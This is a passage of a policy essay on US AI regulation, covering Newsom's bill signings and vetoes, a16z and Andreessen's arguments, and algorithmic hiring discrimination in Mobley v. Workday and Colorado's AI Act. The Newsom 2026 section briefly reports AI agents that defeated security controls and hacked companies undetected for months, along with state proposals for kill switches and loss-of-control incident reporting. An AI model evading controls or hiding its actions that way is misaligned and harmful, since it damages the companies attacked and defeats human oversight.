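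His worry had some basis, because developers cannot easily guarantee that a language model will never write certain things, and a cautious company might have shut children out altogether. For supporters, the purpose of the bill was to keep children away from companions that nobody could make safe. Critics quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) added that the bill would have required factually accurate answers and left companies and regulators to decide what was factual. Technology companies warned that children would lose AI tutors. But as Newsday describes it, the bill covered only systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by remembering personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions, which tutors have little need to do. James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the veto "deeply disappointing".

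That month he also vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have regulated how employers use automated systems to make decisions about workers. He shared the concern about misuse, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on businesses that used even innocuous tools. This closely resembles his complaint that SB 1047 would have regulated the most basic functions of a large system. But he had also faulted SB 1047 for ignoring critical decisions, and SB 7 covered decisions that can cost people their jobs.

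Newsom accepted some strict measures that autumn. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists new protections against deepfake pornography and a law that denies AI developers and users one defence in civil suits. But the bills that would have most restricted companies' products or management practices failed, and each time he said the bill covered too much.

### Stricter laws in 2026

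In 2026 Newsom signed new bills on children's chatbots and automated decisions at work. On 10 September he signed SB 1119, which amends SB 243. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators both to comprehensively assess the risks to children and to submit to independent child safety audits. The law also requires age verification and sets default limits on how long a child can chat. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that injured children or their parents can sue. Newsom had kept his promise without the near-ban he objected to in AB 1064.

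On 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, a new No Robo Bosses Act. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey and colleagues found no other state with such a ban. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result and must notify the worker afterwards. Because the notice follows an actual decision, the act addresses part of Newsom's complaint about SB 7. He signed it despite opposition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which still complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", much as he had a year earlier.

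The other laws he signed that day covered a wide range of present harms. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists protections against surveillance at work, a duty to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and updated laws against deepfake impersonation. Developers of tools that help doctors make decisions must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias, which is a rule on algorithmic discrimination that applies only in medicine. Another of the new laws requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. This makes an engineered pandemic harder to start, but it doesn't regulate any AI model.

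Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

His policy on frontier AI changed at the same time. In September he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires companies to use these assessors or auditors, as Lost Coast Outpost points out. Then, on 18 September, he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent auditors inside the laboratories, and a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. SB 1047 had contained versions of the kill switch and the audits.

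Newsom's order cites recent events as the reason, including AI agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the recommendations that followed on 18 November. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory outside testing during training, development and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The administration also wants authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, but the campaign group AI Special Session quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

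These proposals would go further than SB 1047, which gave the state no general power to order a shutdown. Standards for all AI companies would also meet Newsom's 2024 objection about small models, which SB 53 did not do. SB 1047's annual audits would have begun in 2026, the year of the incidents, while Newsom's own proposals were still recommendations in early December. This timing weakens the possible defence that he asked for evidence in 2024 and acted when it arrived. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that he planned an order to help agencies "hit the ground running" before the legislature had passed anything, and he leaves office in January.

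### What did he prefer?

| Bill | Kind of rule | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier | Vetoed | Ignored how AI is used; size thresholds could mislead the public |
| 18 generative AI bills (2024) | Mostly harm-focused | Signed | Address "specific, known risks" |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier | Signed | Sets baseline safety requirements compatible with growth |
| SB 243 (2025) | Harm-focused | Signed | Safeguards children while encouraging innovation |
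| AB 1064 (2025) | Harm-focused | Vetoed | Might ban children's use of chatbots |
| SB 7 (2025) | Harm-focused | Vetoed | Unfocused notice duties, even for innocuous tools |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Outside assessment of AI | Signed | Allow objective review of safety risks |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Harm-focused | Signed | Builds on SB 243, as promised in 2025 |
| SB 947 (2026) | Harm-focused | Signed | AI should not "come at the expense of workers and families" |

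A preference for light rules, on both present harms and frontier AI, explains all five of Newsom's main decisions on individual bills in 2024 and 2025. The deepfake laws are an exception, since some of them create crimes, but those penalties fall mostly on people who make or spread the images and place little burden on AI companies. September 2024 on its own suggests that he preferred harm-focused rules, because he signed many of them and vetoed the one major frontier bill. But a governor with that preference would probably have favored SB 7 and AB 1064 over SB 53, and in autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed the other two.

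Newsom's 2026 decisions no longer fit that preference. One possible reason is the incidents, which might explain his new frontier policy but have little to do with robot bosses. Another is politics, since Johnson reports that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on their nine bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom's own explanation, reported in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), was that the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". All three may be true, and his decisions alone don't show which of them influenced him.

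Whatever the reason, Newsom's attention to catastrophe did not come at the expense of present harms. In the month when he was most alarmed about AI escaping control, he signed stricter rules for chatbots and employers than he had accepted a year before. But this is one governor in an unusual year, and the legislature had passed those bills by 31 August, before he issued his order on frontier models. The episode is therefore better evidence of what a governor will sign than of how lawmakers divide their time.

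## Do techno-optimist manifestos accept that AI has real harms to address?

In his two 2023 essays, Marc Andreessen fully accepts only one harm from AI, which is its use by criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He treats biased systems, lost jobs and inequality as panics, or as harms that growth will outweigh. Anjney Midha of a16z, the firm Andreessen co-founded, later called concern about AI catastrophe a distraction. Andreessen's second essay instead groups people who worry about extinction with people who worry about ethics, as part of a single campaign against technology.

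### Five fears

a16z published the first essay, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, on 6 June. In it, he answers five fears about AI and says four of them are not real. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’ …* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, so he meant it for policymakers as well as technologists.

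He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argues that AI is code that people own and control, that it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that the people who hold this fear cannot say what would disprove it or how anyone would know that danger was near. Those are fair questions, but the toaster comparison is weak because a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program has no survival instinct and still plays to win, and the AI agents that Newsom cited in his 2026 order were not alive when they hacked companies.

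The next fear is that AI will damage society through what it generates. Andreessen summarizes it as the Murder Robots fear in another form: if the "murder robots" don't get us, "the hate speech and misinformation will". He admits that every society bans some content, such as child pornography, but he expects any restriction to grow until "thought police" control AI. He mentions algorithmic bias in a parenthesis, as the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. This leaves out the kind of bias that most concerns anti-discrimination law. For example, software that scores loan applicants produces a number, and the harm is that people don't get loans. An argument against restricting speech doesn't apply to a rule that lenders must test such software.

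Andreessen also thinks the concern with social harms "branched off from" the movement concerned with extinction. The researchers who criticised the pause letter in March 2023 would have disagreed, since they had just attacked that movement in public.

On jobs, he relies on the standard economic point that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, which creates new work. This explains why earlier machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment, but it does not show that people will get the new work if AI can do that too, and it offers little to someone who has lost their job. On inequality, he argues that owners of a technology get rich by selling it to everybody, and cites Elon Musk, who began with an expensive sports car, moved on to cheaper models and became the richest man in the world. The example shows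 that the wealth from a product can stay concentrated even when the product spreads widely.

Andreessen calls the fifth fear, misuse, "the one I actually agree with". He would address it with existing criminal law and with AI built for defence, such as cryptographic signatures that prove a video is genuine. He writes that he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't already illegal, and that if someone finds one, "we ban that use". There was already a gap, since California's criminal law against distributing sexually explicit deepfakes, which he should have welcomed by his own rule, dates only from September 2024.

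The June essay contains something close to the distraction argument. Andreessen writes that a moral panic can inflate a legitimate concern until it becomes harder to confront "actually serious concerns", and he wants the effort now spent on trying to ban AI to go into defences against its misuse. But he counts fears about "harmful" AI, job losses and inequality among the panics, along with fears of killer AI. The concerns he considers serious are crime and, above all, the prospect that China will dominate AI. He uses the same form of argument as the ethics researchers but treats most of their concerns as distractions.

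### Growth and the cost of delay

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published on 16 October, makes the positive case for speed:

1. Economic growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology.
2. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth.
3. Growth pays for most of what makes lives longer and better, including welfare programmes.
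4. AI is a general tool for solving problems, among them common causes of death such as car crashes and pandemics.
5. Slowing AI down therefore costs lives.

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create to argue that the gains are not just for investors. He uses nuclear power as an example of the harm caution can do. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe.

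The strength of this argument is that it includes deaths nobody else counts. A patient who dies because a treatment came a year late will not appear in any database of AI harms, and no official will have to answer for the death. Andreessen goes further and calls such deaths "a form of murder". That is wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, since murder requires intent, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

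How strongly the argument that delaying AI costs lives counts against a rule depends on how much delay the rule causes and what harm it prevents. Suppose AI will eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 could then lead to up to 50,000 deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the pause would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 160,000. Someone who rejects the pause because of the deaths it would cause therefore has to believe either that it would not lower the risk at all or that catastrophe is close to impossible. Andreessen's main argument for the second belief is that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

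Delay is an even weaker reason to oppose most harm-focused rules. A duty to tell job applicants that software rejected them, for example, doesn't delay a cancer drug. Many small rules might together slow an industry down, but anyone who claims this has to show it for the rules in question.

Andreessen's manifesto concedes more about present harms than its reputation suggests. He accepts that technology creates problems, though he believes more technology can solve every material one. He also calls the complaint that machines take away people's choices by making decisions for them "undoubtedly true, yet more than offset" by the freedom that abundance brings. This doesn't answer a person whom a faulty system has turned down for a flat, since those who gain from the abundance may not be those harmed by the errors, though it may be right for society as a whole. Axios' *Civilization depends on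 more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) complained that he ignored or belittled evidence of social and economic harm.

### One campaign under many names

Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and against life. He lists a dozen names for it, starting with "existential risk". The list also includes "sustainability", "social responsibility", "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. He insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but in an interview, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he named the kinds of people he holds responsible: the press, governments, think tanks, nonprofits, activists, politicians, and executives who may have ulterior motives.

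The list does not rank tech ethics above existential risk or treat one as a diversion from the other. A reader who agreed with it would oppose both SB 1047 and a law against biased hiring software, for much the same reason.

Even people who liked Andreessen's optimism disliked his list. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said the list replaced a better argument, that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself. A Fortune columnist (2023) who called himself all for techno-optimism objected that risk management and tech ethics need not stop progress and can help direct it. Andreessen could reply that institutions set up to guide technology tend to end up blocking it. Nuclear power is a serious example, but it is not enough to condemn everything on a list that includes both extinction risk and content moderation.

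### Effective accelerationism

At the end of the manifesto, Andreessen names his "patron saints". The first two are the pseudonymous Twitter accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, which belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Jezos announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has supported much work on AI safety. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the computing company Extropic. Forbes revealed his identity, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

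In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy. They argue that life does this, and that intelligence helps life do it better. They see capitalism as intelligence on the scale of a civilisation, because it moves resources to whoever finds a use for them. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. In their view, regulation reduces variety, so too much of it slows the process down. They want people to follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

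The step from physics to policy doesn't work, because a future that the universe favours may still be a bad one. A comment under the notes makes this point by imagining a doctor who tells a cancer patient that her body's nutrients will be useful to other living things. Fisher's theorem also fits poorly with concern about present harms. Variety raises average fitness because the less fit leave fewer descendants. The market equivalent is a product that fails after it has hurt its users. The notes contain nothing about what anyone owes those users, or about bias, fraud or deepfakes.

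Verdon addressed harm more directly in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He thought whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He argued that customers would then avoid unreliable systems, and the market would make AI safe more efficiently than heavy-handed regulation. He expected independent auditors to appear without a mandate, since buyers would want proof of reliability.

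This is a real proposal for addressing harm, and it could work where the customer is the person harmed. It works badly for the harms that AI ethics researchers stress most, because those fall on people other than the customer. Employers buy hiring software, for example, so an applicant it wrongly rejects cannot switch to another supplier and may never learn that they had grounds to sue. Employers would be held liable only if the law gave applicants a way to find out, which is one purpose of harm-focused rules.

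Verdon does not reject all talk of existential risk either. He told Fridman that one of the biggest such risks was that a few companies and the government would together control AI. Whittaker also feared concentrated power, but she looked to privacy laws and organised labour to counter it, while Verdon trusts open-source AI and competition.

### What did lawmakers hear?

Some people argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from real harms, and others argue that worries about catastrophe and about present harms are both obstacles. These arguments can sound alike because both are reasons to vote against a rule on frontier AI. But the first gives a lawmaker a reason to take up a bill on biased lending, while the second gives a reason to drop it. Someone who openly holds the second view and opposes both measures is consistent and isn't using the "real harms" argument.

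The manifesto takes the second position. Seven weeks after it appeared, another a16z partner, Martin Casado, took the first in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on 6 December. He warned that unsubstantiated fears "may divert attention and resources" from "real and immediate challenges" such as cybersecurity threats and the protection of consumer data. He proposed no law on either, but this is weak evidence of indifference because the session was about doomsday scenarios. Most of his statement defends open-source AI and warns against falling behind China.

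Casado also told the senators that the industry had solved the "blackbox" problem, which is that people cannot explain how a model reaches its results. That was untrue, and it matters for present harms because a person refused credit by a model may want to know why.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen | The public and Washington | Misuse is real; fears about "harmful" output, jobs and inequality are panics |
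| October 2023 | Andreessen | The public | "Tech ethics" and "trust and safety" are names for a campaign against technology |
| December 2023 | Casado | Senators | Cybersecurity and consumer data need attention that catastrophe talk may divert |
| June 2024 | Midha | Listeners to an a16z interview | Deepfakes, phishing and misinformation need attention instead of catastrophe |

The dates and audiences only partly support the conclusion that a16z told lawmakers one thing and its readers another. Andreessen aimed the June essay at Washington and stated his views openly, while Midha made the distraction argument to the firm's own audience. The statements also came from different people. 404 Media inserted "a16z" after "We" when it quoted the manifesto, but the firm states on its website that posts express the views of the individuals who write them. The two partners seem to disagree about misinformation.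 Andreessen mocked the fear of it in 2023, and a year later Midha wanted the government to concentrate on it.

On a more charitable reading, the three men mostly agree. All of them accept that criminals and hostile states cause real harms with AI. None of them asks for attention to harms that a company causes by using AI as intended, such as discrimination in hiring, though Casado's mention of consumer data comes close. They would then be sincere about "real harms" but mean something much narrower by the phrase than the researchers who made the argument prominent. A senator who heard it from Casado could easily have thought it included bias.

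Andreessen gave little sign of changing his mind by 2026. On 1 January that year, a16z re-released the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. Days later it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a description that still called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. Re-released episodes are weak evidence of anyone's current views, as is a satirical post from later that year in which, according to Coinlive, Andreessen caricatured the arguments for and against AI regulation and drew no single conclusion. The firm's policy staff kept to its earlier position on SB 1047. On The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, again argued for regulating harmful uses and not development.

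## Is "regulate uses and enforce existing law" a real programme for present harms?

Regulating uses and enforcing existing law is a sound programme for harms that victims notice, such as fraud, but a weak one for discrimination by software, which victims can rarely detect. It is also the best defence of people who used the distraction argument against SB 1047. Someone can consider catastrophic risks speculative, take present harms seriously and still oppose new AI statutes, because laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights already apply. That position is consistent as long as those laws work and the person wants them enforced.

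### What a16z proposed

In January 2025, the firm's head of AI policy argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how they make it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. He wrote that there are "no exceptions in the law for AI", so a company that uses AI to cheat customers or violate civil rights is already liable. Prosecutors may lack the skills or staff to bring such cases, so he proposed technical training, more resources and better coordination between agencies. He would accept new laws if they addressed risks for which there is evidence and their benefits exceeded their costs, including harm to competition.

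Perault is right that lawmakers left the internet's basic protocols alone, but they do regulate how manufacturers design cars, aircraft and medicines. His principle of regulating uses also allows most harm-focused rules. For example, a duty on employers to test their hiring software is a rule about use, so anyone who opposes it needs another argument.

In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* in September 2025, Perault objected to Colorado's AI Act, which required impact assessments for high-risk uses. He argued that a start-up without a lawyer would have to work out whether its product was high-risk, and that the assessment might do little about bias. He preferred an alternative introduced by Colorado legislators that would have made it explicitly illegal to use AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination statute. He also said he had asked people what a law on uses would miss and had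 heard few clear answers. But he conceded that existing law is "probably not where we end".

In December 2025, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* turned these ideas into proposals for Congress. Lawmakers would declare that using AI does not excuse anyone from liability, tell enforcement agencies to look for gaps in existing law, and give them the budget and experts to bring cases. States would keep their power to enforce civil rights and consumer protection law. The proposals on children go well beyond existing law. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Providers would have to offer parental controls for users they know to be teenagers, and make clear to those users that the AI is neither human nor a licensed professional. They would also need protocols for users who talk about suicide. In 2024, Midha had asked for rules on high-risk applications without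 naming any, and the roadmap names several.

The firm's next paper, *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), dealt with state laws. It started from the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault argued that judges rarely have the data to make that comparison. They wanted every state AI law to come with an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm it addresses and a list of alternatives, and to be reviewed every six to twelve months. They also wanted state attorneys general to publish regular audits of the benefits of their own state's AI laws and the costs that other states' AI laws impose on it.

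This is close to an impact assessment for legislation, from a firm that dismisses impact assessments for AI as paperwork. The two positions are compatible, since a state government has more staff than a start-up. But lawmakers can't show how common a harm is if companies hold the evidence. The paper invites companies to report what state laws cost them, but not how often their products wrongly turn people down.

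None of these documents names a harm-focused bill that the firm supports, though the Colorado alternative comes closest. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* (April 2026), Perault said the firm could support making it a crime to use AI to solicit a minor for sex, but that bills with such provisions sometimes also barred minors from AI tools, which the firm opposes. His colleague Collin McCune mentioned the Kids Online Safety Act as a way to win Democratic votes but added that it had problems.

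The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed SB 1047, backed a more specific measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal bill against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act* quotes the Chamber as citing the "lack of current authority" to combat such images. The Chamber repeated its support in an April 2025 letter to the House (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Those who rely on existing law should support new legislation when they find a gap, as the Chamber did here.

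### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Hiring software is a harder test than deepfakes, because a person who loses a job to a faulty score sees only a rejection email. American law lets applicants sue over intentional discrimination, but a program's intent is difficult to establish. The alternative is disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, without intent. To win on that ground, an applicant has to do roughly four things:

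1. Find out that software screened the application.
2. Show that the software, and not a recruiter's own judgement, led to the rejections.
3. Show that it turned down a protected group at a disproportionate rate, which takes data on other applicants.
4. Overcome the employer's justification, usually that the criteria relate to the job.

Derek Mobley has been trying to do this since 2023. He is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening tools from the software firm Workday and received no offers. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue disparate impact claims, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The federal claims that went forward concern race, disability and age, according to Duane Morris'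 *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

Workday rejects the accusations. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it said that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at race, age or disability. If that is accurate, it answers a charge of intentional discrimination but not one of disparate impact, because a qualification can be much rarer in one group than in another.

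In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, based on the allegations in the complaint and without requiring proof at that stage (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. So far the case supports Perault, since the judge applied discrimination law to an AI vendor without needing an AI statute.

The plaintiffs then had trouble getting evidence. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. The ruling also covered the testing code, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. Workday did not have to produce data on people who had applied for jobs with its customers either,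 because under its contracts the customers own that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to get it from hundreds of employers.

Workday has since used the missing evidence as an argument. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, in which the company asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 at all. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). These are one side's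 arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The software may well be fair, but nearly four years into the case neither the plaintiffs nor the public can tell.

### What a duty to assess and disclose would change

A law could have required employers to tell applicants when software scored them, and required someone to test the software for unequal results by race, sex, age and disability and publish the findings. Applicants would then have known which employers used the features, leaving little to argue about who belonged in the group. The published findings would have given the plaintiffs a start on showing disparate impact. Workday could still have kept its lawyers' private tests confidential, but not the required findings.

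The plaintiffs would still have had to prove that the software caused their rejections. The published tests might also have shown no disparity, which would have helped Workday and spared everyone years of litigation. Perault is right that an assessment won't eliminate bias. Its main value here would be as evidence, which people need to use the existing law he wants enforced.

His preferred alternatives don't supply this evidence. He said that he would rather penalise "the harm that you can see clearly", but a rejected applicant cannot see it clearly. A rule that AI is no defence doesn't supply the evidence either. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Such a rule would do little against Workday, which argues that employers made the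 decisions and that most plaintiffs can't show the AI ever scored them, rather than blaming its AI.

Disclosure duties also have costs, and they need enforcement. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Mills notes that a state audit in December 2025 criticised how the city enforced the law. Perault's worry about start-ups is also partly valid, though a legislature could exempt small firms or put the duty on large employers.

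### The order against disparate impact

Perault's case for existing law weakened three months after he made it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directs the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The order cannot repeal those laws, so applicants can still sue. But it ends federal enforcement of the doctrine best suited to software, which is also the one Mobley's federal claims depend on.

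The EEOC had backed him against the motion to dismiss, which the court mostly rejected in July 2024, and had cited its own guidance on how to check hiring algorithms for unequal effects, which it later deleted. The agency can also demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone has filed a lawsuit, which matters a great deal when the main obstacle is missing data. Perault proposed more money and training as remedies, but these cannot make up for an instruction not to bring the cases.

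The law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in 2025 that private suits and state agencies would take over much of this work, and they can do some of it. In June 2026 the judge allowed claims against Workday under California law because the company is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. State agencies can enforce their own civil rights statutes, and many can demand records as the EEOC does, but an applicant's protection then depends on the state.

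Private suits are a less reliable substitute because they depend on diligent lawyers and on grouping many small claims. In January 2026 the judge said the evidence indicated that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". If the judge accepts Workday's argument that each job must be examined separately, most of the 15,000 would have to sue alone over a few rejections, which hardly anyone could afford.

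Even the right to bring the age claim is in dispute. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. The judge in Mobley's case disagreed and in July refused Workday an early appeal. An older applicant who sued in Chicago or Atlanta, which those circuits cover, could not bring the claim that 15,000 people have joined in California. Perault may be right that the law has no exceptions for AI, but in those circuits this part of it does not protect job applicants.

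a16z had good reason to object to the order, having answered calls for new rules by pointing to civil rights enforcement. The four policy documents above that it issued after April 2025 don't mention the order or disparate impact. The roadmap asks Congress to make sure that civil rights statutes apply to AI, without saying whether that includes unequal effects. A year after the order, Perault suggested more resources for enforcement agencies, including the Justice Department's civil rights division, as an idea that might appeal to Democrats. He did not mention that the division was under instructions to drop a whole category of cases.

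This silence is weak evidence that the firm approved of the order, since it may have objected elsewhere and a venture capital firm does not comment on every executive order. It is stronger evidence that restoring disparate impact enforcement was not a priority for the firm. The roadmap gave Congress detailed advice on apprenticeships, energy and cyber defence, and a request to restore that enforcement would have fitted under its first heading, "Punish harmful uses of AI".

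## What did industry do when states regulated algorithmic discrimination?

Industry split over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination. Some sellers of business software praised its approach while asking for cuts, and other trade groups opposed it outright. Before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a much weaker law. The act is a good test of the argument that law should govern uses of AI and not models, because it did much of what opponents of SB 1047 said they wanted. It regulated software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, and Colorado's governor had already signed it when those opponents campaigned that summer.

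### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as "high-risk" if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. Consequential decisions were those that affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A substantial factor was any AI output that assisted the decision and could change the result. The act would therefore have covered an employer who used a software score to choose whom to interview.

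Developers of these systems and deployers, the businesses that use them, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers answered only for risks from the uses they intended and contracted for. With hiring software, the duties would have worked like this:

1. The developer tells the employer what kind of data it trained the system on, what the system's known limits are and how it tested for discrimination.
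2. The employer runs a risk management programme and completes an impact assessment, which it repeats every year and after any substantial change to the system.
3. Before the decision, the employer tells applicants that it is using the system and what for.
4. A rejected applicant receives the main reasons, including how far the system contributed and what data it used, and can correct errors in that data.
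5. The applicant can appeal, and a person must review the decision if that is technically feasible.

If a company learned that its system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the Attorney General, who alone could enforce the act. The court would presume a company had taken reasonable care if it had followed the act's requirements, unless the Attorney General proved otherwise. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions.

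The act would have solved part of the problem that Derek Mobley faces in his suit against Workday. A rejected applicant in Colorado would have known that software had screened the application and how much the software had contributed to the decision. The applicant would still have struggled to show that the software turned down a protected group at a disproportionate rate. The act let the Attorney General demand a company's impact assessment, but it exempted these documents from the state's open records law and did not require anyone to publish test results.

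### Who supported it and who opposed it?

A state senate committee took testimony on the bill on 24 April 2024. The software alliance BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday, praised the committee for focusing on high-risk uses. It called impact assessments "an important tool for fostering accountability" and said the public should be assured that companies have thoroughly vetted systems that could affect civil rights.

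BSA also asked for substantial cuts. It wanted the bill to cover only decisions on whether a person gets something, not the price or terms. It also wanted legislators to delete the duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General and the section on general-purpose models, which it thought singled out a technology instead of a use. The final act has no section on general-purpose models, but it keeps the reporting duty and covers prices and terms.

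In its testimony, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, gave a possible reason for the industry's favorable response. It said that key parts of the bill's first three sections followed Workday's model legislation "almost verbatim". The Colorado bill drew on a Connecticut one, and CDT noted that the working group behind the Connecticut bill had four members from AI companies and their trade associations but none from unions or civil rights groups.

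CDT wanted a stricter bill and got some of what it asked for. The version it criticised gave people no explanation after a decision, but the final act required one. The act also adopted CDT's wording on how companies should deliver notices, which had to go directly to the consumer, in plain language and in every language the company normally does business in. The act was therefore tougher than the text CDT had traced to Workday, but it did not include the independent audits or the right for individuals to sue that CDT had wanted.

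Workday still publicly welcomed the act, a harm-focused rule that applied to its own product. Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* reports that the company congratulated the governor on signing "a critical first step" and hoped other states would align with it. Supporting the act may have carried little risk for Workday, since only the Attorney General could enforce it. But the act would also have required Workday's customers to tell applicants when its software had counted against them, which a company defending a discrimination suit would not want.

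The Consumer Technology Association, which represents technology companies, opposed Colorado's AI bill at the hearing. It warned of "heavy-handed regulation" and listed seven faults in the text, but did not suggest another way to deal with biased decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the association and others urged the governor to reject the bill after it passed.

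TechNet, a network of technology executives, relied on existing law in a memo to legislators. It cited the powers of the Food and Drug Administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, and argued that any new law should fill gaps between them. It also gave examples of useful AI, including a tool from the hiring software company HireVue that matches candidates to jobs, which one customer had used to hire more women.

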